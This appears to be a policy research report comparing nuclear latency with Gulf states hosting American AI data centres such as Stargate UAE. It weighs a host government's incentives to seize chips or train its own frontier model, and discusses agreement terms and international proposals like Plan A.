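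Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, were more sceptical about how much protection latency gives, and drew attention to the outside pressure it attracts. Cause and effect are again hard to separate. A state may build an enrichment plant because it expects trouble, which would make latency look more dangerous than it is. The bias could also run the other way, if a state is allowed to build a plant because it has powerful allies.

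In his book *Influence without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann combines statistics with case studies. He argues that a latent state can deter enemies without a bomb, for instance because an attack might prompt it to build one. Latency can also bring influence in negotiations. But it can provoke arms races and preventive attacks, particularly when other governments believe the state is already moving towards a weapon. Latency is therefore more useful to a state that shows restraint.

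### Latency as a bargaining tool

A state can sometimes win concessions by threatening to build a bomb and offering to stop in return. Volpe argues in *Atomic Leverage* (2017) and his later book *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that getting closer to a bomb strengthens the threat but weakens the offer. Without the relevant technology, a state can't make a credible threat. If it could finish a bomb in weeks, the threat is credible, but other governments have little reason to trust its promise to stop, because it could accept the concessions and build the bomb anyway.

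A simple formula expresses the trade-off:

value of a deal = harm from a breakout × (chance of breakout without a deal − chance with a deal)

The other side should never pay more than this. The numbers in the table are invented to show how the two chances interact.

| State's position | Chance of breakout without a deal | Chance with a deal | Reduction that the deal buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little relevant technology | 5 percent | 2 percent | 3 points |
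| Beginning to make bomb material | 50 percent | 10 percent | 40 points |
| Weeks from a bomb | 80 percent | 60 percent | 20 points |

Volpe finds that a state's bargaining position is strongest near the middle of this range, around the point where it becomes able to produce bomb material. Anything that makes its promise of restraint more believable, such as inspections or dismantling equipment, lets the state ask for more in return.

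By 1992, the IAEA's analysis suggested that North Korea had probably already produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs. In 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for power reactors, which an American-led consortium was to build. Construction of the first reactor started only in 2002 and stopped a year later, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

Promises made in return for restraint must also be credible. South Africa's leaders did not expect sanctions to end if they gave up their weapons programme, because other countries were also punishing apartheid, so they had little to gain from stopping. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left the deal three years later.

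### The UAE's 2009 agreement

In its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, giving up the most useful form of nuclear latency before it had any. In return it gained access to American nuclear technology and, as important, American approval for a programme in a region where reactors arouse suspicion. A South Korean-led group then built four reactors at Barakah in Abu Dhabi, which now produce about a quarter of the country's electricity.

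American law did not require the UAE to make this promise. The Atomic Energy Act, as amended in 1978, requires most recipients of American nuclear exports to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities. It also provides for a halt to exports if a country tests a nuclear device or breaks its inspection agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). American officials began calling the UAE's stricter terms the "Gold Standard". Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, reports that Taiwan was the second to accept them and that the State Department almost immediately played down the label.

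Saudi Arabia has refused to follow. Squassoni (2018) told Congress that enrichment and reprocessing are essential to latency and that the kingdom was reluctant to renounce them. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia announced their own nuclear agreement. It included plans to explore an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia that Americans would build and control, according to *Trump Throws Cold Water on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) from FDD, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Iran. A day later, Trump wrote that there would be no enrichment and that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia normalising relations with Israel.

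The U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement sent to Congress in late August could nevertheless allow enrichment on Saudi soil to just under 20 percent, most of the way to weapons grade, according to FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026). Two side letters remained classified. For three decades, Washington had written its Middle Eastern agreements to prevent enrichment plants, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Letter to Congress on Nuclear Cooperation with Saudi Arabia*.

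The UAE has kept to its nuclear restraint since 2009, partly in return for a US assurance that its terms would be no worse than those of any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East. That assurance is in a minute attached to the two countries' 2009 agreement. If a Saudi enrichment plant goes ahead, the Emirati government could ask Washington to reopen the agreement.

Experts disagree about whether the United States should demand the Gold Standard. Miller advised Washington to stop demanding it, according to *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017). In a Belfer Center policy brief, he warns that the decline of the American nuclear industry leaves Washington with less trade to use as leverage. Buyers who dislike its conditions can go to other suppliers. Sokolski supports the demand, arguing that the NPT protects only peaceful activities that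 inspectors can effectively safeguard, and that making nuclear fuel is not one of them.

### Why a cluster resembles an enrichment plant

Barakah gives the UAE little latency. Its fuel arrives from abroad as finished rods, with far too little U-235 for a bomb, and the country has no plant to enrich it further. The reactors need new fuel regularly, so a supplier can eventually shut them down by ending deliveries. Used fuel contains plutonium, and Wohlstetter showed that even plutonium from a normally run power station could make a powerful bomb. But to extract it, the UAE would first have to build a reprocessing plant, which its agreement forbids.

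The same centrifuges in an enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how the operator arranges them and how long the uranium stays in the process. An AI cluster is similarly flexible, because chips that run models for customers today can train a model next month, although the network between them may need work. The cluster also needs no regular fuel deliveries. It consumes mainly electricity, which the host controls, and can run for years on the installed chips.

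The American-controlled enrichment plant that officials considered for Saudi Arabia would be the closest nuclear equivalent of a hosted cluster. The host would have the machines on its territory while foreigners ran them, much as Urenco keeps its centrifuge technology closed to the United States. The plant would be easier to inspect than a cluster, because inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, while a cluster produces no material to weigh. Even so, Sokolski reports that the IAEA loses track of many bombs' worth of material each year at declared fuel-making sites.

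### Iran as a threshold state

Iran tested whether a state can safely stay close to having a bomb. In March 2025, American intelligence officials told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon. In mid-2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked that June, the United States joined in, and both attacked again in 2026.

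Squassoni (2026) argues that Iran's enrichment capability triggered the attack on it. She finds it inconsistent for Washington to offer Saudi Arabia the same technology, and in late July she judged that the war was no closer to ending Iran's programme. She treats the capability itself as the danger, whichever government has it.

Earlier research puts more weight on which state has the capability. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) found that governments attack another state's nuclear programme when they believe that state might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive once it has them. Fear of retaliation or international criticism did little to stop them. This fits Iran, whose leaders had long been hostile to Israel and had supplied weapons to groups that fought it. It also explains why nobody has bombed the enrichment plants in Japan, Brazil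 or the Netherlands.

International inspection offers limited protection against attack once another government feels threatened. Many of the nuclear programmes that states have attacked were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards, according to an introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. An attack can also lead the target to continue its work in secret. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely without outsiders' knowledge, and Miller judges that it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon by the 1991 Gulf War.

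Governments could draw opposite lessons from Iran. One is that latency invites attack and is better avoided. The other is that Iran's mistake was to stop short, since North Korea completed a bomb and has not suffered a similar attack. The Iranian case is evidence against the idea that latency reliably deters, but it does not show which lesson is right, because Iran's missiles, allies and long conflict with Israel would have made it a likely target even with a smaller nuclear programme.

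### Which findings apply to hosted clusters

Wohlstetter's argument applies best to Gulf AI clusters, and even understates the problem. A state seeking a bomb eventually has to break a promise or leave a treaty, but neither Gulf state has publicly made such a promise about frontier AI, so the host can openly buy chips, train engineers and rehearse smaller runs. His test for inspections, whether they give warning in time to respond, also applies. Monitoring might fail that test if it took three months to detect a secret run on a tenth of the full Stargate UAE.

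How often states have sought nuclear weapons is a poor basis for predicting what a Gulf government will do with AI. In Miller's data, a country started a weapons programme in about one year out of 400. Governments had strong reasons not to, including the NPT, the risk of attack and the lack of any commercial use for a bomb. Far more states are likely to want a strong AI model, because it can earn money and improve public services, and Emirati institutions already train and publish models. Fuhrmann's finding about training scientists may still be relevant, since engineers who work beside foreign operators acquire skills that a national project would need, but neither his data nor Miller's measures the size of that effect for AI.

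Outside scrutiny should restrain a host at American-run sites, where the operator's staff are present every day. Scrutiny would be much weaker at a cluster that a ministry owned and ran, because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's inspectors. Miller's figures on intelligence also suggest a risk of false alarms. Analysts overestimated the weapons work of countries with visible programmes, and could likewise mistake a large commercial training run for a breakout.

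A cutoff by foreign suppliers takes effect more slowly for chips than for reactor fuel. The United States dominates the market for advanced AI chips more than it has dominated the reactor market in recent decades, so its threat to stop sales is serious. But a host could finish a training run on the chips it already had, so the threat should discourage a government that wants to stay near the frontier for years more than one that wants a single model.

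The evidence on preventive attack applies only loosely to Gulf data centres. Iran struck them during a wider war, and there is no sign that it did so to stop an Emirati or Saudi AI model. Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding would become relevant if another government came to see such a model as a direct threat.

Volpe's trade-off applies to any state that can offer to stop short of a capability, and a Gulf host could make such an offer when bargaining over chips. Its promise of restraint is worth most before the training run finishes. After that, the host can hand over one copy of the model and keep another, and no inspector could prove that it had deleted them all. A state that has made bomb material, by contrast, can still give it up, and inspectors can watch the material leave the country.

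## How hosting changes a Gulf state's reasons to hold back

The Gulf governments have so far shown restraint on frontier AI, but they are not known to have promised it. Just Security found that the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments in return for the July 2026 export rule. Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applications over training new models even before the war with Iran, but the government can change that emphasis at any time.

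### Official aims and actual projects

Emirati officials talk more about selling AI than about having the best model. In October 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, argued that the UAE could export intelligence instead of energy, according to Abigael's *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026). The National (2026) quotes the AI minister, Omar Al Olama, as saying that the UAE exports its models to help countries that cannot build their own. The investment minister, Mohamed Hassan Alsuwaidi, came closest to expressing a different aim in May 2025, when he described the American and Chinese approach to AI as trying to "boil the ocean", Fortune (2025) reports. His remark suggests doubt about an expensive race, but it does not rule out the UAE joining one.

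The UAE also keeps building models, and they are getting larger. In September 2026 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) released K2 Horizon, a set of six models with between 0.9 billion and 375 billion weights. The largest has about twice as many weights as Falcon 180B. Anyone can inspect the code and training data, according to MBZUAI (2026). The models are still aimed below the frontier. Hector Liu, one of the project's directors, told The National (2026) that every model was built to compete with the best open models of its size.

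Recent business deals are mostly about using AI. Just Security mentions work by Saudi Aramco and IBM on industrial applications, and by G42 and the Spanish bank Santander on banking tools. The South China Morning Post describes an Emirati strategy of investing heavily in American frontier companies and exporting Emirati language models to neglected markets.

All this is weak evidence that either government has chosen restraint, because neither has yet had enough chips for a frontier training run. It is even weaker evidence about the effects of hosting, because Stargate UAE was probably not yet running in mid-November 2026. For now, claims about how hosting changes a government's reasons rest on argument.

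### Access to foreign models

A government that can rent the best models has less need to train its own. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi's crown prince met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the two sides signed several agreements, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). The state oil company, ADNOC, signed a multi-year contract with OpenAI and G42 for AI agents, as Stanciuc reports in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (2026). Renting is clearly better for ordinary government work, because training a model from scratch on the first phase of Stargate UAE might take 11 months, including experiments, and the result would probably be at least a year behind the best models.

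The argument is weaker for sensitive work. Eric Leandri runs Aleria, an Emirati company that sells "sovereign" AI, meaning systems under domestic law and control. He told The National (2026) that the country needs such systems for only about 30 percent of what it does, but that this part is the most critical. Leandri has a commercial interest in saying so, but a defence ministry would have good reason to keep its data off an American company's servers. Eric Xing, the university's president, adds that researchers need to examine and improve a model, which they cannot do if they can only send it queries.

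These reasons to control a model do not require it to be the best in the world. A ministry could run an open-weight model on its own chips. Peng Xiao called frontier open models "essential" when G42 joined an industry alliance started by Nvidia (Combs, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, 2026). With rented and open models, a Gulf government can probably meet most of its needs without training a frontier model of its own.

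Hosting gives a Gulf state a reason to hold back only while the state has access to US chips and models. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that the Biden-era export rule, which Trump withdrew, covered the weights of closed frontier models as well as chips. A later administration would therefore have a precedent for restricting both.

### Dependence on future chips

The Emirati plans need many years of American deliveries. In December 2025 Al Olama described a data centre that would produce 60 trillion tokens, but did not say over what period. He told The National (2025) that the plan was certain "as long as our partners work with us". Sam Winter-Levy, the Carnegie analyst who worked with Phillips-Robins on an assessment of the Gulf deals, expects the Gulf states to depend on American chips for the foreseeable future, according to Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025).

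China could not easily replace American chips in 2025. Just Security cited projections that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would make about 400,000 AI chips for Huawei that year. The preliminary US-UAE understanding covered 500,000 a year for the UAE alone, and those chips were more powerful. Huawei's first planned deployment outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000 chips.

But the threat of a cutoff restrains a host only if it expects deliveries to continue as long as it holds back, so unpredictable American policy can weaken restraint even when each decision is strict. Just Security warned in 2026 that the July rule could be vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington, and that political scrutiny would probably grow if Congress changed hands. Democrats won both houses that November. G42's approval also expires in April 2027. If Emirati leaders became convinced that deliveries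 would soon stop whatever they did, they would have little to lose by acting first, while their chips were still new.

### Bargaining power

Hosting gives a Gulf state a way to put pressure on Washington. Winter-Levy told Arab News that Washington could limit licences, but the Gulf states could freeze payments, go back to Chinese providers "or even try to seize control of the chips". He was listing ways each side could pressure the other, and did not predict a seizure.

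A host also gains influence without making threats. Transformer notes that the country where compute is located has more say over copyright, safety rules and who may use the chips. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment argued that the countries hosting the new data centres would help decide who controls AI. A seizure would drive the operators away and end most of its influence, so a host that values that influence has a reason to hold back.

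Hosting may give a Gulf state little influence. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht asks whether the UAE, or any country, can become an "AI oil state". An oil exporter sells something its customers cannot produce at home, but a Gulf state that sells compute has to import the chips from its main customers' own country, and those customers can build elsewhere. Just Security calculated that a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States if the war delayed it by six months, raised construction costs excluding computing equipment by 10 percent, and led to insurance costs of 0.5 percent of the investment a year.

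The host gains bargaining power once American companies rely on the site. This gives it more to lose from a breakout, but it also makes Washington's threat to punish one less believable, because sanctions would hurt American companies too.

### Growing skills and the host's own chips

Over time, hosting can also make breakout easier. The university set up its Institute of Foundation Models in May 2025 and has since released several generations of K2 models, according to Middle East AI News. The institute's managing director, Richard Morton, called one of them a base for training all the others. Ibrahim (2026) reports that it belongs to a national plan to bring every stage of AI into the country, from data and compute to applications. G42's planned share of imported chips would give these teams more computing power.

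Much of this growth would have happened without hosting. Emirati researchers trained Falcon 180B on rented machines two years before Trump announced the deals. Engineers who maintain an American company's cluster learn about its cooling, networks and faults, but not necessarily how its tenants train their models. The UAE government's plan to train 80,000 federal employees as experts in AI agents will mostly produce skilled users. Some of the model-building expertise is in California, at an MBZUAI laboratory that the UAE could lose in a break with Washington.

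The direct contribution of hosting is probably chips and people who can keep them running, which would shorten the time a Gulf state needs to gain working control. The benefits that encourage restraint, such as model access, new chips and influence over American companies, depend on good relations with the United States, but the trained engineers and installed machines would remain after a break, when the government would have most reason to use them.

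### The host's choice as an inequality

A host government that weighs only costs and benefits will hold back while:

V > p × G − C

V is the value of the continued supply that the host would lose by breaking out, including chips, support and access to foreign models. G is the value of having its own frontier model, and p is the chance that a breakout would produce one. C is the harm from penalties, such as sanctions or an attack, which the host is assumed to suffer whether or not the breakout succeeds.

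In an example with invented numbers, continued supply is worth $40 billion to the host and a national frontier model is worth $120 billion. A breakout attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, and the penalties would cost $30 billion either way. The expected gain from breakout is 0.5 × 120 − 30, or $30 billion. This is less than the value of continued supply, so the host holds back. The table changes one number at a time.

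| Quantity | Value in the example | The host breaks out if it is | What could cause the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued supply (V) | 40 | below 30 | The host expects a cutoff anyway |
| Chance of success (p) | 50 percent | above 58 percent | Better engineers or more chips of its own |
| Value of its own model (G) | 120 | above 140 | AI becomes more important militarily |
| Penalties (C) | 30 | below 20 | Washington needs Gulf money or bases |

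A 17 percent rise in either the chance of success (p) or the value of the model (G) would reverse the result. The value of supply (V) would have to fall by a quarter to do the same, or the penalties (C) by a third. This order depends little on the invented numbers. At the tipping point, p × G equals V + C, so p × G is larger than either V or C alone. A given percentage change in the chance of success therefore matters more than the same percentage change in supply or penalties.

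Losing access to foreign models affects both sides of the inequality. Suppose it lowers the value of supply from 40 to 35 and raises the value of a national model from 120 to 135. The expected gain becomes 37.5, more than the 35 still at stake, so the host breaks out. With only one of these changes, it would still hold back. Washington could therefore cause a breakout by withdrawing model access to punish the host in a smaller dispute.

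The inequality applies only to actions that would make the host lose its supply. An Emirati ministry that trained a model on chips it had bought under the July rule would break no known agreement, so it might lose nothing and face no penalty. In that case, it would go ahead whenever the expected value of the model exceeded the cost of the run. Current arrangements strongly discourage the UAE from seizing a cluster but do little to discourage it from training a frontier model independently.

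### The American debate over the deals

The Trump administration wants other countries to use American AI. Its July 2025 plan proposed exporting more AI hardware and software to allies, along with work on checking where chips are, according to TimesLIVE (2025). The law firm Davis Polk describes the goal as American primacy in the international market. Officials also argued that China would supply the Gulf if the United States did not, although China's low output in 2025 made that unlikely in the short term. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, pointed to two commercial benefits: more customers for Nvidia and extra computing capacity for American companies short of it.

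Just Security's 2026 analysis argues that Washington gave up control over compute and got little for it. It finds no visible Emirati concessions on relations with China or Russia. It also reports that the chip approvals of November 2025 came after Sheikh Tahnoun, the UAE's national security adviser, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff.

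Most of the criticism concerns China. Winter-Levy told Arab News that sensitive American technology could leak to adversaries, or that adversaries could use AI systems in the Gulf. But the 2025 Just Security article also considered the host's own ambitions, noting that American officials might fear that a single national project would eventually take over all the chips on the Abu Dhabi campus. One unnamed official thought that the world's most powerful AI training site in 2029 could be in the UAE.

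Other analysts would sell the chips on stricter terms. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends supporting projects led by Microsoft while staying cautious about the UAE's wider plans. Before the 2025 deals, Tim Fist, a policy researcher, told Transformer that conditional access to compute could develop into an international system like the "Chips for Peace" proposal.

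Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* proposes more specific conditions, which would limit Gulf investment in Chinese AI, replace some Chinese cloud services, and steer Gulf money towards American projects. In 2024 Saudi Aramco's venture fund joined a $400 million investment in Zhipu (now Z.ai), the Chinese developer of the open-weight model GLM-5.3.

A Gulf state could meet all of Lawfare's conditions and still train a frontier model. The conditions might help indirectly, because a host without Chinese suppliers would lose more if American deliveries stopped. Washington can still write such terms into Saudi licences. It has already given the UAE much of what it could have offered in exchange, although the expiry of G42's approval gives it a chance to negotiate.

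### Terms that would slow a breakout or encourage restraint

Five terms for a hosting agreement would each affect a different part of the host's calculation.

| Term | Effect on breakout time | Effect on the reasons to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the host's share of the chips | Longer, unless the host seizes the rest | Lowers the chance of success without a seizure |
| Several operators with separate systems | Longer, because the host must take over each one | Brings more companies into the dispute |
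| Deliveries in stages | None for chips already installed | Keeps future supply at stake |
| Keys held abroad | Possibly unlimited for weights, shorter for chips | Lowers the chance of success |
| Counting hosted chips | None directly | Makes growing capacity visible and open to negotiation |

A host limited to one fifth of the complete Stargate UAE would have about 404,000 H100-equivalents. On the earlier assumptions, a frontier training run in January 2028 would take 110 days on the whole campus and about 550 days on the host's share, twice Epoch AI's practical limit of nine months. The host could still repeat Grok 4's training run on its share in about seven weeks.

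Dividing the campus equally among four operators would have a similar effect. A host that seized one operator's quarter would need about 440 days for the frontier run. To finish sooner, it would have to take over several systems and combine them.

Staged deliveries work best when the host has to pass an audit before each one. Just Security suggested linking later deliveries to equal progress on data centres in the United States, but that would serve a different purpose. The threat to withhold chips weakens as the final delivery approaches, though the host's need to replace worn-out chips could extend it. The withdrawn Biden-era rule would also have required American companies to keep at least half of their compute at home, according to Rhodium Group. This would make a cutoff easier for Washington to carry out, because American developers would depend less on the Gulf.

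Keys held abroad protect weights much better than chips, unless the chips also need regular permission to run.

An agreement that counts hosted chips must specify which country's total they belong to. If they counted towards the host's total, each foreign cluster would leave the host less room for its own. If they counted only towards the operator's country, the host's latent capacity could grow without appearing in its figures.

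*Verifying The Stack* (2026), by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, proposes a permanent role for independent third parties in checking compliance, with more oversight where the risk is higher. The firm discloses that it helped design G42's compliance system.

Inspectors could not tell from any of these terms whether a national training run is allowed. An agreement could require the host to declare any run above a set size, such as 10²⁶ operations, and guarantee it reliable access to foreign models as long as it complied. An undeclared run above that size would then clearly violate the agreement, and the host would have more to lose by starting one.

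### Third countries in Plan A and other proposed agreements

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, calls its Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China would pause frontier training and later resume it under joint rules. Each would place new data centres in third countries where the other could easily reach them, so that the danger of seizure would keep both from cheating. In the passage quoted in hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, China's data centres would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, and the hosts would receive money, jobs and a share in the new AI economy. If the agreement collapsed, the United States and Canada would move to take over the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips first.

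This arrangement would work less well in the Gulf. American troops are based near Stargate UAE, so China could not threaten the site as easily as it could threaten one in Mongolia. The host would also be a regional power with its own AI companies.

Under Plan A, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), other countries would follow the rules as observers with little or no vote. In return, they would get data centres, access to models and a share of the wealth. They would have more reason to hold back, because a state that broke the rules could lose all three. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and contributed to the plan, considers the offer generous but not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. Large Gulf clusters make that less certain. He reports an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The full Stargate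 UAE would hold 1.75 percent of the world's compute in early 2028, more than the 1.5 percent left untraced. Inspectors could hardly overlook such a site, but they could not audit it unless the UAE agreed.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains why additional AI powers would be a problem. Under the plan, American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. With a third power such as Europe, some data centres would have to be within reach of each rival, so the United States would have to trust China to destroy part of Europe's compute. A Gulf state that owned its clusters would raise the same difficulty, and the agreement would also have to specify who sent the messages to its chips. The article cites the plan's projection that countries other than the United States and China will hold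 45 percent of the world's compute in 2040.

Such messages are a form of the offline licensing described earlier and would protect a hosted cluster against seizure in the same way. They do not exist yet, and neither does much of the plan's inspection technology. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that governments would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors.

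Belfield proposes letting only states with certified AI regulation import advanced chips, which would give a Gulf government a lasting reason to accept inspection. He also proposes a joint frontier project between the United States and its allies. A host that joined could get some of the benefits of a frontier model without training one itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much longer halt, possibly lasting decades. Because the frontier would become easier to reach over the course of a halt, Gulf clusters would need to be under inspection from the start.
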